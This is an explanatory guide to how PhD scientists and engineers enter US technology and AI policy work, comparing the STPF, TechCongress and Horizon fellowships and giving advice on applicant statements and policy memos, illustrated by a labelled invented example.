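# How scientists and engineers with PhDs move into technology and AI policy careers

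## What is a science or engineering PhD worth in policy work?

Technology policy covers government decisions about funding, buying, regulating and restricting technologies, such as which research gets public money, which computer chips a company may export and how an army may use artificial intelligence. In the United States, elected politicians and senior officials make these decisions, but their staff do most of the preparation. Some of those staff have PhDs in science or engineering. One way for them to enter this work is a policy fellowship, which pays an outside expert to work in a government office or policy organisation for a fixed term, usually one year.

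Policy work happens mainly in Congress, federal agencies, and think tanks (organisations outside government that research policy questions and present recommendations to officials). A PhD is worth more in some of these places than in others because the daily work differs.

### The work in three places

Congressional staffers who work on legislation belong either to a personal office, which serves one member, or to a committee, which drafts and examines bills in one subject area. Their tasks overlap a good deal. According to *Congressional staffer*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that has published much of the argument on this subject, staff develop ideas for bills, draft the text, recommend how the member should vote, help choose hearing witnesses and write the member's questions. Senator Ted Kennedy estimated that staff do 95% of the detailed drafting and negotiating. Technologists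 do the same work. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technical people in congressional offices, lists their duties in *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* as educating members and staff, writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions.

ASLO, a society for aquatic scientists, says in *Careers in Public Policy* that congressional staffers spend 90% of their time communicating with other people and have to be generalists. One Senate staffer may handle the environment, Native American affairs and education. House staffers usually cover more subjects, and committee staff cover fewer. Staffers commonly work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. They almost always work for one party and rarely switch.

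Agency work is harder to generalise about. Federal agencies, like the White House, belong to the executive branch, which carries out laws and spends most federal money. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, some agency staff run laboratory experiments, some design research programmes and others manage multimillion-dollar defence contracts. In AI, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips companies may export and where, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests what advanced models can do. Career civil servants stay on when the presidency changes hands, while the political appointees above them usually leave. Agencies move slowly, their procedures are hard to change, and applicants may wait months for a reply. White House offices move faster. About 2,000 people work there, under great pressure, and a news story can change their plans for the day.

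Think tank researchers have the most time to think and the least power. They turn long research projects on technical subjects into recommendations, then try to get those to the right official at the right moment. Reaching that official depends on trust built over years, and the attempt often fails. Andrew Selee, a former executive vice president of the Wilson Center, said that if the test is getting policy implemented, most think tanks "would probably fail most of the time". Some think tanks lean towards a party, which helps or hurts them depending on who holds office, while others avoid taking sides.

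According to 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (February 2026), most jobs in Congress depend less on technical knowledge than jobs in agencies or think tanks do. Nobody has measured this, but it fits what the jobs involve. An agency scientist who tests AI models uses technical knowledge every day, while a House staffer who covers a dozen subjects uses it only when a relevant one comes up.

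When Harvard's Belfer Center interviewed people in and around Congress, none of them thought it had enough scientific and technical expertise to deal with emerging technology. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress after six years as a House staffer, recalls in the Roll Call column *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that he was "increasingly underwater as tech issues popped up". Where expertise is that scarce, one person who has it can have a lot of influence. Julie Chon, for example, spent six years in finance before she moved into policy and joined the staff of the Senate Banking Committee. After the 2008 financial crisis, she wrote speeches for Senator Dodd, shaped his positions, and picked the two outside experts who made the case to senators and staff for regulating derivatives. The draft bill then included strong regulation of derivatives.

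Chon had learned her subject in a job, though, which raises the question of whether a doctorate is a sensible way to acquire one.

### Whether to start a doctorate

80,000 Hours generally thinks a PhD is not worth doing for someone whose aim is a policy career. A US doctorate can take six years or more, and its benefits are usually limited outside academia and certain technical niches. In six years, a person could instead finish a two-year policy master's degree and work for four years. In a congressional office, a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. They would also be building career capital, the skills, contacts, credentials and knowledge that make later jobs easier to get and do well, in Washington, where most federal policy jobs are. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that most foreign policy jobs do not require a PhD, and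 that the years may be better spent climbing the ranks or working in the private sector.

80,000 Hours makes exceptions to this advice for people who have already started a PhD, for UK doctorates (which take less time), for certain executive branch jobs where a PhD is valued, and for research-heavy roles outside US policy. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* adds exceptions for people who want to keep an academic career open, who can research a relevant policy topic during the doctorate, or who could not afford graduate school without PhD funding. That funding matters because the leading policy master's programmes mostly charge between $31,000 and $66,000 a year in tuition before financial aid.

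The same guide does not generally recommend getting a science or engineering degree to work in policy, but it says policy can be a good option for people who already have one or want one for other reasons.

Both can be right because they apply to different decisions. A 22-year-old comparing graduate schools can still use the six years for something else. A 30-year-old with a finished thesis can't get those years back, so the length of a PhD should not affect her decision. She needs to know which jobs the degree opens now and what she still has to learn. A fourth-year student should weigh only the two or so years that remain, and may not need to choose between finishing and leaving, because TechCongress takes applicants who have completed their coursework and are still writing the dissertation.

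### How far the argument holds

The case against starting a PhD depends a good deal on timing. Policy tends to change during short periods when an event or discovery pushes an issue to the top of the agenda, which 80,000 Hours calls policy windows. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and new meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*. Someone who begins to learn the subject when the window opens is probably too late. For readers who expect the most important AI decisions within three to five years, 80,000 Hours therefore recommends fellowships that put people into government quickly, and shorter or part-time master's degrees rather than long doctorates.

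That guide appeared in November 2025, so the period in question runs to about 2030. A student who enters a US doctoral programme in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033, which on that forecast is after the decisions the doctorate was meant to inform have been made.

But the forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, policy on a subject is seldom settled in one window. The Surgeon General's report linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1964, and Congress did not ban cigarette advertising on television and radio until 1970. Tobacco regulation as a whole took decades of hearings, bills and bargaining. During COVID-19, people who had already worked on biosecurity for years became go-to advisers, which supports building deep expertise as much as moving quickly. If AI policy develops as slowly as tobacco policy did, someone who graduates in 2033 will still have plenty to do. 80,000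 Hours partly accepts this. It favours investing in some career capital unless a person is highly confident that AI matching human abilities across the board will arrive by about 2027, but it adds that people more often overestimate than underestimate how long they need to become useful in AI policy.

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* states that advanced degrees, including PhDs in relevant fields, are often required or strongly preferred for senior roles and can let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. It also advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because promotion to a senior one usually takes so long. Together, these points suggest a doctorate is more useful for agency work than the general advice implies, since it can let its holder skip some of the slowest promotions. However, the review says the same of policy master's and law degrees, which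 take two or three years. The PhD has a clear advantage over them only for posts that call for a doctorate in particular, as some senior science policy and research funding posts do.

A few fellowships also ask for a PhD. The American Mathematical Society's *AMS Congressional Fellowship* requires a PhD or an equivalent doctoral-level degree. According to Illinois Physics' *Now Open*, the American Physical Society's equivalent accepts either a PhD or a master's degree with three years of relevant work. TechCongress pays more for experience. Its senior fellows will receive $100,600 in 2027, compared with an annual rate of $78,000 for early-career fellows, according to a notice from America's Future (2026). Postgraduate study and work both count towards the eight years of experience required for the senior grade, so a six-year PhD counts the same as six years in a job.

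The advice against starting a PhD for the sake of policy work still mostly holds, at least for people who want to work on AI soon. It is much weaker for people drawn to agency science or research funding, and it is not a reason for people who already have a PhD to stay out of policy.

### What the training gives and what it leaves out

*Science Policy Careers for PhD-Trained Scientists* (Guerra, Pomeroy and Heustis, 2020), the closest study of what scientists bring to policy, draws on interviews with only 26 people in science policy: ten scientists with PhDs who had made the move, eight people with policy degrees, and eight senior staff who had hired or managed people from both backgrounds. The scientists said their background had given them persistence, problem-solving skills, experience of failure and an understanding of uncertainty. The managers, but not the scientists, mentioned knowledge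 of the scientists' own field. The managers also found policy graduates less disciplined with data and statistics.

The groups largely agreed that scientists arrived knowing little about how government works, and that many were not used to working fast or keeping things confidential. Several people brought up scientists' egos, and one manager said that "scientists need to understand that science policy is about policy, not science".

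The scientists thought their policy-trained colleagues were more comfortable with risk, even though they counted their own familiarity with uncertainty as a strength. Research teaches people to describe uncertainty carefully and then reduce it, usually with another experiment. A staffer whose boss votes tomorrow has to recommend yes or no on the evidence already available, and a doctorate offers little practice at that.

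A PhD also doesn't teach anyone to work to a political calendar, since a thesis chapter can usually be a month late and still be useful. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so most proposals have to be added to legislation that Congress must pass anyway, such as the annual defence authorisation act. Even an excellent analysis may have to wait a year for the next chance if it arrives after the committee has settled its text.

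The policy-trained interviewees thought scientists had particular trouble writing briefly and recognizing that persuasion achieves more than a statement of facts. A policy memo, a short document that sets out a problem and the options for a decision-maker and recommends one, may get only a few minutes of its reader's attention. Weak writing is a serious disadvantage in policy work. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy* that no formal credential would assure him that a person will add value, and he calls written output "in some sense the currency" of AI policy careers.

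Scientists can learn these things, as the interviewees repeatedly said, but mostly outside the laboratory. When Guerra and colleagues asked the ten scientists where they had learned a list of career skills, only three of the skills came mainly from formal training: knowledge of the discipline, data analysis, and gathering and interpreting data. The researchers found their interviewees through personal and professional contacts, and everyone they interviewed already worked in policy. The study therefore doesn't cover scientists who tried the move and gave up, or show how many of them there are.

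### Testing fit before committing

Most of these gaps show up quickly when a scientist tries a little of the work. Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a free website from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, is a sensible place to begin, with profiles of the main institutions and advice on networking. Reading is the easiest part of the work to try. Staying current with hearings, reports and new studies is a large part of the job, and TechCongress (2025) advises setting aside time for it every week. A scientist who resents the habit after two months has learned that the work may not suit them.

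The next step is to talk to people who work in policy. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal coffee meetings are not unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington. The best question is probably what the person did yesterday, hour by hour, because it is hard to tell from a job title what the work involves. A scientist can also write a two-page memo on a current policy question in her own field and ask someone in policy to mark it up. She gains nothing by waiting until the memo is perfect, and TechCongress calls it a trap to wait for the perfect moment to write.

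Guerra and colleagues also suggest that students take a course in another school of their university, work with its government relations office, and join student government. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI governance, runs a selective six-day, full-time course. An internship takes longer, usually months, and often means giving up income, but it is the only one of these ways to try policy work that includes the job's hours and interruptions.

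Being a poor fit for one policy workplace doesn't necessarily rule out the others. A chemist who cannot stand having three urgent tasks at once should probably avoid a House office, but might be very happy designing a research programme at the Department of Energy.

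## How do the main fellowships select and place scientists?

A scientist who has tried policy work and liked it can apply to three well-known programmes in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, has run the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) since 1973. TechCongress places fellows only in Congress. The Horizon Fellowship, run by the institute that produces Emerging Tech Policy Careers, places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies.

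TechCongress, Horizon and STPF fellows all work full time for a host office, which is the congressional office, agency or think tank that directs their daily tasks. All three programs also have a matching stage, when fellows or finalists and host offices interview and choose each other. The biggest practical difference is that TechCongress and Horizon award the fellowship before matching begins, while finalists for STPF's executive branch places don't have it yet and can get through most of the process without receiving one.

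### STPF

STPF has the strictest entry rules. According to the State Department's *AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Program*, applicants must be US citizens and have a PhD or equivalent doctorate when they apply. Engineers can instead qualify with a master's degree and at least three years of work after it. Applications close on 1 November each year, and fellows serve from 1 September to 31 August. Most assignments at the State Department can run for a second year. An older notice from Vanderbilt University, *Time to apply for AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships*, says applicants must complete every degree requirement by the deadline, so someone who finishes in mid-November has to wait a year. Dual citizens can apply, but federal employees cannot.

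Fellows received between $83,000 and $115,000 in 2022-23, plus health insurance and allowances for travel, training and relocation, according to Data Community DC's *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*. Pay may well have changed since.

Most fellows go to executive branch agencies. Those at the State Department may work on quantum computing, computer chips or undersea mining. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has hosted more than 395 fellows since 2000. Fellows there help staff plan, develop and oversee research programmes.

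AAAS chooses finalists for these executive branch placements and gives them a week to interview with agencies. Andrea Henle, who was a finalist in spring 2024 and was placed at the National Science Foundation, describes the process in a post for AAAS. Finalists usually receive a list of openings with job descriptions about a week beforehand. Some have interviews scheduled before the week starts, and from Monday afternoon finalists may email any other office on the list to request one. Henle started with two interviews and arranged nine more this way, for a total of eleven in five days. She travelled to them around the Washington area by public transport and ride-share, though other finalist weeks may be virtual.

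Henle recommends starting with the five to ten jobs a finalist most wants, because some offices fill their schedules quickly and turn people down. She asked every office the same few questions and wrote down the answers because, once the week ends, AAAS asks finalists to rank the placements they would accept and uses the rankings in matching. She also suggests going to the informal happy hours with current fellows, who are often more candid than the offices.

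Congressional fellowships work differently from executive ones, partly because their funding comes from elsewhere. Host offices funded the executive fellows, while about 30 partner scientific and engineering societies funded the congressional ones, according to a 2013 AAAS notice, *Science Technology Policy Fellowships* (2013). AAAS sponsored only two congressional places in about 2023, according to the Society for Neuroscience. Each partner society sets its own deadline, degree requirements and stipend (Hobnob Blog, *Fellowships and Internships in Washington, DC*). For example, applications for the geoscientists' 2026-27 fellowship closed on 26 January 2026, almost three months after the usual STPF deadline (American Geosciences Institute, *Fellowships*). A scientist who wants to work in Congress should therefore look at her own society's fellowship first.

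AI specialists can also enter through a small AI cohort that AAAS runs in Congress, formerly called the Rapid Response Cohort. Since the 2026-27 cycle, they have been able to apply directly through the STPF application, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS also invites nominations, including of people who work in industry.

AAAS chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates in 2025, according to Wood (2025), writing for the engineering college at the University of Texas at San Antonio. That acceptance rate, below 3%, covers one small cohort in a popular subject, so it is weak evidence of the odds elsewhere in STPF. One of the six, Guenevere Chen, had 11 years on a university faculty and a $3.1 million grant for a training and research programme. A new PhD who applies to the AI cohort can expect to compete with people like her. Lawyers, former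 fellows, research scientists and corporate technology chiefs took part in Chen's interviews. After a two-week orientation and another round of interviews, she joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office.

### The fall in STPF places

STPF has shrunk quickly. It had 284 fellows in 2021-22 (ASU News, 2021, *7 ASU graduate alumni earn placements in prestigious science policy program*) and 300 the following year (Yau, 2022, *STPF ushers in 50th anniversary with its largest fellowship class*). In 2023-24 it had 276, with 237 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress. By 2025-26, AAAS counted 148, with 102 in the executive branch and still 38 in Congress.

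Executive places therefore fell by 57% in two years, while congressional places did not fall. AAAS gave no reason in its announcement of the 2025-26 class. One possible explanation is that agencies, which pay for executive fellows, had less money or less freedom to take them on; societies pay for most of the other fellows. A fall in applications or a decision by AAAS may also have contributed. AAAS cautions that the class size changes in the first few months of each year, partly because some fellows wait longer than others for security clearances, but such delays are unlikely to explain a gap of 135 people. It is unclear whether the fall continued into the class that started in September 2026.

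AAAS has also begun to place scientists outside government. Its Pathways to Policy Fellowship, piloted in 2025-26, sends fellows to nonprofits, companies and think tanks. It had six fellows in its first year, so it replaced very few of the lost agency places. A scientist who had planned on an agency fellowship would probably do better to apply to a partner society or another programme as well.

### TechCongress

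TechCongress puts less weight on degrees. It accepts people from technical bachelor's, master's and doctoral programmes and from coding bootcamps, provided they have enough experience and can explain technology to non-specialists. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants must be US citizens or people covered by Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which protects some immigrants who came to the country as children. Fellows don't need a security clearance, although committees that handle classified material may be reluctant to take them.

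TechCongress's early-career fellows have two to six years of experience after their first degree, and its senior fellows have at least eight. Doctoral study counts as experience, so someone who finished college in 2020 and applies in the summer of 2027 has seven years, even if she has never had a job outside a university. That puts her in an intermediate tier, where the stipend depends on experience, and she can ask to be considered for both levels.

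TechCongress applicants remove their names from their résumés, including from any publications they list, so the first reviewers do not know whose application they are reading. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a technical panel then scores each application on motivation, qualifications and technical translation, which means explaining a technical subject clearly to a non-specialist. Candidates who pass have a 20-minute interview, and some go on to a 45-minute one. TechCongress checks references before it makes offers and does not give rejected applicants individual feedback.

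Applications for the January 2027 TechCongress fellowship closed on 25 June 2026, and TechCongress aimed to settle the cohort by mid-November, about 20 weeks later, although it estimates that selection takes eight to ten weeks. Anyone who has to give notice at a laboratory or decide on a postdoc would be safer planning for the longer wait.

TechCongress matches fellows with congressional offices after the fellowship starts. Fellows spend their first three weeks in Washington on orientation, which covers legislative procedure, memo writing and investigations, and includes visits to companies and research groups. They spend the next three weeks meeting offices and choosing one. TechCongress arranges interviews with offices that have asked for a fellow and uses its contacts to reach others. It reports that all 95 of its fellows have found a place. The 2026 cohort had 15 people, who went to personal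 offices and committees in both the House and the Senate, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

TechCongress pays early-career fellows $6,500 a month, an annual rate of $78,000, but the 2027 fellowship runs only from January to October, so they receive $65,000. They can extend by two weeks, and senior fellows, who serve for the full calendar year, can extend by a month. TechCongress also pays up to $2,000 towards moving and another $2,000 towards the first month's accommodation. All fellows have to live in the Washington area.

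### Horizon

Horizon pays much more, and it treats a PhD as a substitute for work experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 cohort, which has three levels. Junior fellows typically have no PhD and less than three years of full-time work. They receive a base salary of $78,000, serve for six months and can work only in think tanks. Fellows, the next level, need either a PhD or at least three years of relevant work. They receive $130,000, serve for 12 months and can also work in Congress or the executive branch. Senior fellows typically have 12 or more years of experience and receive at least $190,000. Everyone gets a further $17,000 towards benefits, and some fellows stay for a second term.

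A new PhD with no other work experience therefore starts at $130,000, which is $52,000 more than a junior fellow's base salary. Three years in a relevant job lead to the same level, and a US doctorate usually takes longer, so the higher salary alone is not a strong reason to get one.

Horizon is also the most open of the three to non-citizens. Applicants for 2027 had to be eligible to work in the United States, according to a notice at Rutgers University. Horizon's call for the 2025 cohort, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, listed citizens, green card holders and students on Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign students work temporarily in their field. Host offices may be stricter, so non-citizens should check the rules for the executive branch and Congress before choosing a track.

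Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. Training is remote and part-time from January to March, so fellows can keep a job or finish a thesis while they learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos. It ends with a weekend in Washington, where fellows meet people working in the field.

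In April and May, fellows decide which organisations to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. Salaries start only when placements begin, usually in the summer. Past placements include the Department of Commerce, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Horizon reports a matching rate of nearly 100% and more than 100 fellows and alumni.

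### The three compared

| | STPF | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Doctorate complete at the deadline, or an engineering master's plus three years of work | Flexible; new PhDs and people still writing a dissertation can apply | None required; a PhD gives entry at the middle level |
| Who may apply | US citizens | US citizens and people covered by DACA | People eligible to work in the US |
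| Deadline | 1 November each year; partner societies set their own | 25 June 2026 for January 2027 | 30 August 2026 for summer 2027 |
| Matching | Executive finalists interview for a week, then rank placements | Weeks four to six of the fellowship | April and May, before the placement starts |
| Length | 12 months, often renewable | January to October (early-career) or December (senior), plus a short optional extension | 6 months (junior) or 12 months, with a possible second term |
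| Pay | $83,000 to $115,000 in 2022-23 | $78,000 annual rate (early-career) or $100,600 (senior) | $78,000 (junior), $130,000 (fellow) or $190,000 and above (senior) |
| Host offices | Mostly agencies and Congress; a few outside government | Congress | Agencies, Congress and think tanks |
| Number of fellows | 148 in 2025-26 | 15 in 2026 | More than 100 fellows and alumni over all years |

The STPF and TechCongress classes together have only 163 people, so even a strong applicant should have another plan. The programmes lead to different jobs, so pay is a poor reason to choose between them unless the applicant has debts or a family to support. TechCongress best suits someone who is sure she wants to work in Congress. Horizon suits people who work on emerging technologies and would consider a think tank. STPF is still the obvious choice for, say, a marine biologist who wants to work at a federal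 agency, although the programme is much smaller than it was three years ago.

### When a new PhD can start

A physicist who will defend her thesis in May 2027 could start more than a year earlier in some programmes than in others, because their rules on unfinished degrees differ.

Horizon would have suited her best. It accepted students who would graduate by summer 2027 and could start work by August, so she could have applied by 30 August 2026, trained while writing up, interviewed around the time of her defence and started that summer. TechCongress could have taken her earlier, in January 2027, if she had finished her coursework and applied by 25 June 2026, but she would then have had to finish her thesis in the evenings after long days in Congress.

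By December 2026 she has missed both deadlines. TechCongress will next open applications in summer 2027, for fellowships starting in January 2028. If Horizon keeps to the same calendar, she can apply by late August 2027 and start in summer 2028. The main STPF competition has the latest start. She will not have the degree by 1 November 2026, so she has to apply by 1 November 2027 and start on 1 September 2028, almost 16 months after her defence.

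She might get to Washington sooner through a partner society. For example, if the American Physical Society takes applications in the winter and accepts applicants who will finish their degrees before the fellowship begins, she could start in September 2027. She should ask the societies now, because their rules vary and some deadlines fall in January. Otherwise, she needs at least seven months of other work before TechCongress, such as a short postdoc or a research job at a think tank. A student who will defend a year later has time to avoid the gap by applying to Horizon in the summer before her final year.

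### Who pays for fellows in Congress

A congressional office that takes one of these fellows gains a staff member whose salary comes mainly from outside funders. This helps offices that cannot afford a technical expert, but it also raises the question of what the funders get in return. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making foundation, was funding fellows in Congress through Horizon while Congress was considering AI regulation. Open Philanthropy was already a major funder of work on the dangers of advanced AI, and critics worried that its money would give its views too much weight in legislation.

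Horizon says it funds the placement and stays out of the work. It told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* that what fellows work on is "really up to the fellow and the host organization". Under its 2027 call, the host supervises and directs them. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. Its definition covers past, present and future activities, paid or unpaid, board positions and consultancies, as well as the interests of a partner or dependants. Its fellows must also follow House and Senate ethics rules.

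These safeguards deal with a fellow who takes instructions from a donor or stands to make money from a bill. Selection is a harder problem, because Horizon chooses the fellows, trains them for ten weeks and introduces them to offices. A donor could affect what Congress hears without ever speaking to a fellow, by funding experts on one set of risks and not another. A conflict-of-interest statement would not reveal this, because the fellow may sincerely hold views that the donor likes.

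The host office provides a check on sponsors' influence because it interviews fellows, can turn them down, and can ignore their advice. An office without technical staff also has to get technical information from outside, and lobbyists are usually willing to supply it. Scientific societies have interests too, most obviously in research funding, but about 30 of them pay for congressional fellows, so no single society has much influence over the whole group. Sponsors' influence is a greater concern when one foundation pays for many of the people working on one subject.

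Settling the dispute would require comparing the advice of fellows who have outside funding with that of other staff who have similar expertise, but this is hard because most advice to members of Congress is private. An applicant can at least ask a programme who would pay for her place, and tell the host office the answer before it decides whether to take her.

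## How does a scientist turn research experience into a policy application?

A scientist can use the same research in a policy application as in an academic one, but she has to show what she could do for a host office rather than what she has discovered. She therefore needs to pick different parts of the research and explain them to people outside her field. It also helps if she has already written something for policy readers and talked to people who do the job.

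### What policy employers value

Guerra and colleagues asked all 26 people in their Harvard interview study which skills a science policy career requires. Written and oral communication came up most often among scientists, policy graduates and senior managers alike. The managers emphasized humility and respect more than the other two groups did.

Todd Moss, a former State Department official who now runs a think tank on energy poverty, looks for humility when he hires. In Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, he says the best candidates are comfortable with the subject but know they still have a lot to learn. He thinks people who consider themselves the world's leading expert are unlikely to have much effect, because policy work means getting the best available result from a messy situation, which they may see as failure. Moss himself works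 on nuclear power without knowing any nuclear engineering, and calls people who do when he needs their expertise.

People from academia often want to understand their subject a little better before they apply, and can put off the move for a long time, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute*. Horizon selects its fellows for ambition as well as humility, according to ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, so an applicant who mainly apologises for what she doesn't know will probably do badly.

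Almost everyone in the Harvard study had volunteered or done extracurricular work during graduate school, and they credited it with getting them into policy. They may be right, but everyone in the study had successfully entered policy, and most career advice in this field also comes from people who got in.

### Writing the applicant statement

The MIT Communication Lab, which trains engineering graduate students to coach their peers, has written a detailed guide to the STPF applicant statement. The guide recommends treating the statement like a job interview, by deciding beforehand what to get across and bringing evidence for it. Under its method, the applicant first reads the selection criteria, then claims a skill, gives evidence for it, and explains why it matters to the host office.

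STPF's criteria have included a commitment to using science to serve society, willingness to work outside one's own field, skill at putting theory into practice, and the ability to organise people and build consensus. An applicant can list these and write something she has done next to each. Former fellows or members of partner societies usually review the statements first. They have many to read and score them against a rubric, so the Lab advises applicants to use the rubric's words. If leadership is on the rubric, someone who started a reading group should say that she led it. Using the rubric's words only helps when the applicant backs them up with evidence.

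The other three steps structure each paragraph. The claim is a plain sentence about what the applicant can do. The evidence is a brief, concrete example. The reasoning connects the example to work she might do as a fellow. Scientists are probably most likely to leave out the reasoning, because readers of an academic application already know why the research matters.

The MIT Communication Lab also warns applicants to propose work that the host office can do. An applicant for an executive branch position, for example, should be careful about proposing a policy that only Congress could enact. That would suggest to reviewers, many of whom have worked in government, that she doesn't know what the job is. Someone who wants to join a congressional committee should explain why she prefers it to a member's personal office.

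MIT Communication Lab's *Annotated Executive Application Statement* (2022) reproduces a real statement, limited to 7,000 characters (roughly 1,000 words), by someone with a PhD in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The applicant opened with the reasons for applying rather than an anecdote, then summarised the thesis in one paragraph. The next paragraphs described skills gained from the research, such as judging which parts of an AI technique are new and where it is likely to fail. The applicant then suggested specific work, including helping a technology agency develop standards, and offered to work on cybersecurity while admitting to not being an expert in it. According to the Lab's notes, the statement has more technical background than most. The extra detail was justified because the applicant's research, unusually, bore directly on the government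 work they wanted.

A professor who is used to writing academic references will probably describe the applicant's technical ability, so the applicant should ask him to also cover how she works with people and explains things.

### One dissertation in three texts

The following example is invented, including all the numbers. A machine learning researcher has written her dissertation on software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. She summarises it for other researchers like this:

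> We study the robustness of convolutional classifiers for pneumonia detection under covariate shift. A DenseNet-121 model trained on radiographs from three hospitals had a sensitivity of 91% on held-out data from those hospitals and a mean sensitivity of 78% at eight others. We derive a stratified estimator of site-level sensitivity and bound its error. With 200 confirmed cases per site, the estimator detected a significant decline at seven of the eight external hospitals. We discuss limitations from label noise and the retrospective design.

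She applies for an executive branch place and hopes to work at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals. One paragraph of her applicant statement becomes:

> I can find out whether an AI tool will work in the places where an agency plans to use it. For my PhD, I tested software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It missed 9 cases in 100 at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 22 in 100 at eight other hospitals. I designed a check that needs only 200 past cases from each hospital, and persuaded radiologists at all eight to help me run it. The VA faces the same problem when it buys software for hospitals across the country. As a fellow, I could help its staff design tests, and I would be glad to do similar work on AI tools outside medicine.

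She cut the name of the model, the estimator and the error bound because they don't help a reviewer decide whether she would be good at the job. She restated the software's 91% sensitivity as 9 missed cases in 100, which is the same result in terms anyone can understand. She also cut the limitations, which matter more for judging the finding than for judging her skills, though she should be ready to discuss them in an interview.

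She now mentions persuading the radiologists. She left this out of her summary because it was not a research finding, but it is her best evidence that she can organise people. Her last sentence answers the criterion about working outside her field. She also kept her proposal within the VA's powers. Offering to make private hospitals run the same test would have been the mistake the Lab warns about.

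Now suppose she wants to work in Congress as well, and practises by writing a one-page memo to a Senate staffer. Her outline is:

> To: Legislative assistant for veterans' health
>
> From: Policy fellow
>
> Date: 2 March
>
> Re: Amendment to test AI X-ray software at VA hospitals
>
> - **Recommendation:** The senator should offer an amendment to the veterans' health bill requiring each VA hospital to test AI X-ray software on 200 of its own past cases before doctors rely on it. The committee needs the text by 16 March.
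> - **Problem:** Software that works at one hospital can fail at another. In one study, missed pneumonia cases rose from 9 in 100 to 22 in 100 when the software moved to new hospitals.
> - **Local testing:** A local test catches most failures. It found the problem at seven of eight hospitals and would cost about $20,000 per hospital.
> - **Options:** (1) Require the test, which protects patients but delays new software by about two months. (2) Ask the VA to test voluntarily, which is faster, but the VA can refuse. (3) Do nothing, which costs nothing now but leaves hospitals to discover failures through missed diagnoses.
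> - **Main uncertainty:** The study covered one product and no VA hospitals, so it justifies a test but not a ban.
> - **Implementation:** The VA's Under Secretary for Health would set the pass mark and decide which products the rule covers.
> - **Decision needed:** May we ask the Senate's legislative counsel to draft the amendment this week?

The memo now summarizes her dissertation in three short sentences. It no longer mentions her achievements, because the staffer needs to decide about an amendment and has no reason to assess her career. Most of the memo comes from outside her research. She had to find out which bill was moving, when the committee wanted text, what the test would cost and who would run it.

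Engineers often forget to ask who will carry out a rule. Neil Chilson, a software engineer who became a lawyer and then chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told the Horizon Institute for Public Service (2026) that engineers tend to expect laws to run like code. They write a definition of AI and assume it will be read the same way by a state attorney general, who may have different motives. Chilson's organisation has built a website that takes a draft AI law and uses AI to imagine how people with different interests would apply or abuse it. Showing a memo's proposal to a few sceptical colleagues would serve a similar purpose.

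### How a memo differs from a paper

A policy memo opens with the conclusion that a research paper would build up to. People in Washington call this BLUF, for "bottom line up front". MIT Communication Lab's *Policy Memo* recommends putting the main recommendation first, followed by background, evidence, and specific steps to carry it out. Duke University's *Writing Memos* (2024) adds that the subject line should be informative too. Busy people often read only the headings and the first sentence of each paragraph, so each heading should state its point. Someone who reads only the heading "23% of West Virginians Rely on Medicare for Health Insurance" still learns a fact, but would learn very little from "Importance of Medicare in West Virginia".

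STPF semi-finalists have had a week to write a one-page memo on a topic from a list. In AAAS's *The STPF Application*, a fellow describes writing one to the director of the National Institutes of Health about communication training for scientists. The fellow pictured a staffer reading it on a crowded train and made sure the first two or three lines would be enough. The memo called the training low-cost, so it had to give a figure. The fellow advises applicants to choose a subject they know or care about, since they may have to defend the memo in an interview. The fellow also advises them to stop researching early enough to write. In a policy job, they may have only 30 minutes to produce a one-page memo.

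Unlike a paper, which can report a finding and call for more research, a memo has to recommend something or set out the options fairly enough for someone else to choose. USC Libraries emphasizes this shift from findings to recommendations. A memo about a bill should give the bill number, as MIT Communication Lab's *Letter of Support* recommends for letters to Congress.

Scientists probably find uncertainty the hardest part. One person Guerra and colleagues interviewed thought researchers are wary of taking positions partly because they fear looking political. In a paper, scientists list every important limitation so that other researchers can judge the work, but a memo has room only for limitations that could change the decision. In the invented example, the memo can omit label noise but should mention that the study included no VA hospitals, because that affects how far the senator should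 go. Leaving it out would mislead her, and the VA would probably raise it anyway.

Moss learned to write this way in government. At his think tank he had written papers full of statistical tables, but as an official he never saw one. He received summaries, usually a page or less, with only what he needed to make a decision. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, most of his policy work now consists of unpublished one- and two-page memos, each written for a particular person. He also chooses questions that officials are already worried about, because even a clear answer to a question they aren't asking is no use to them.

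### Building a writing record

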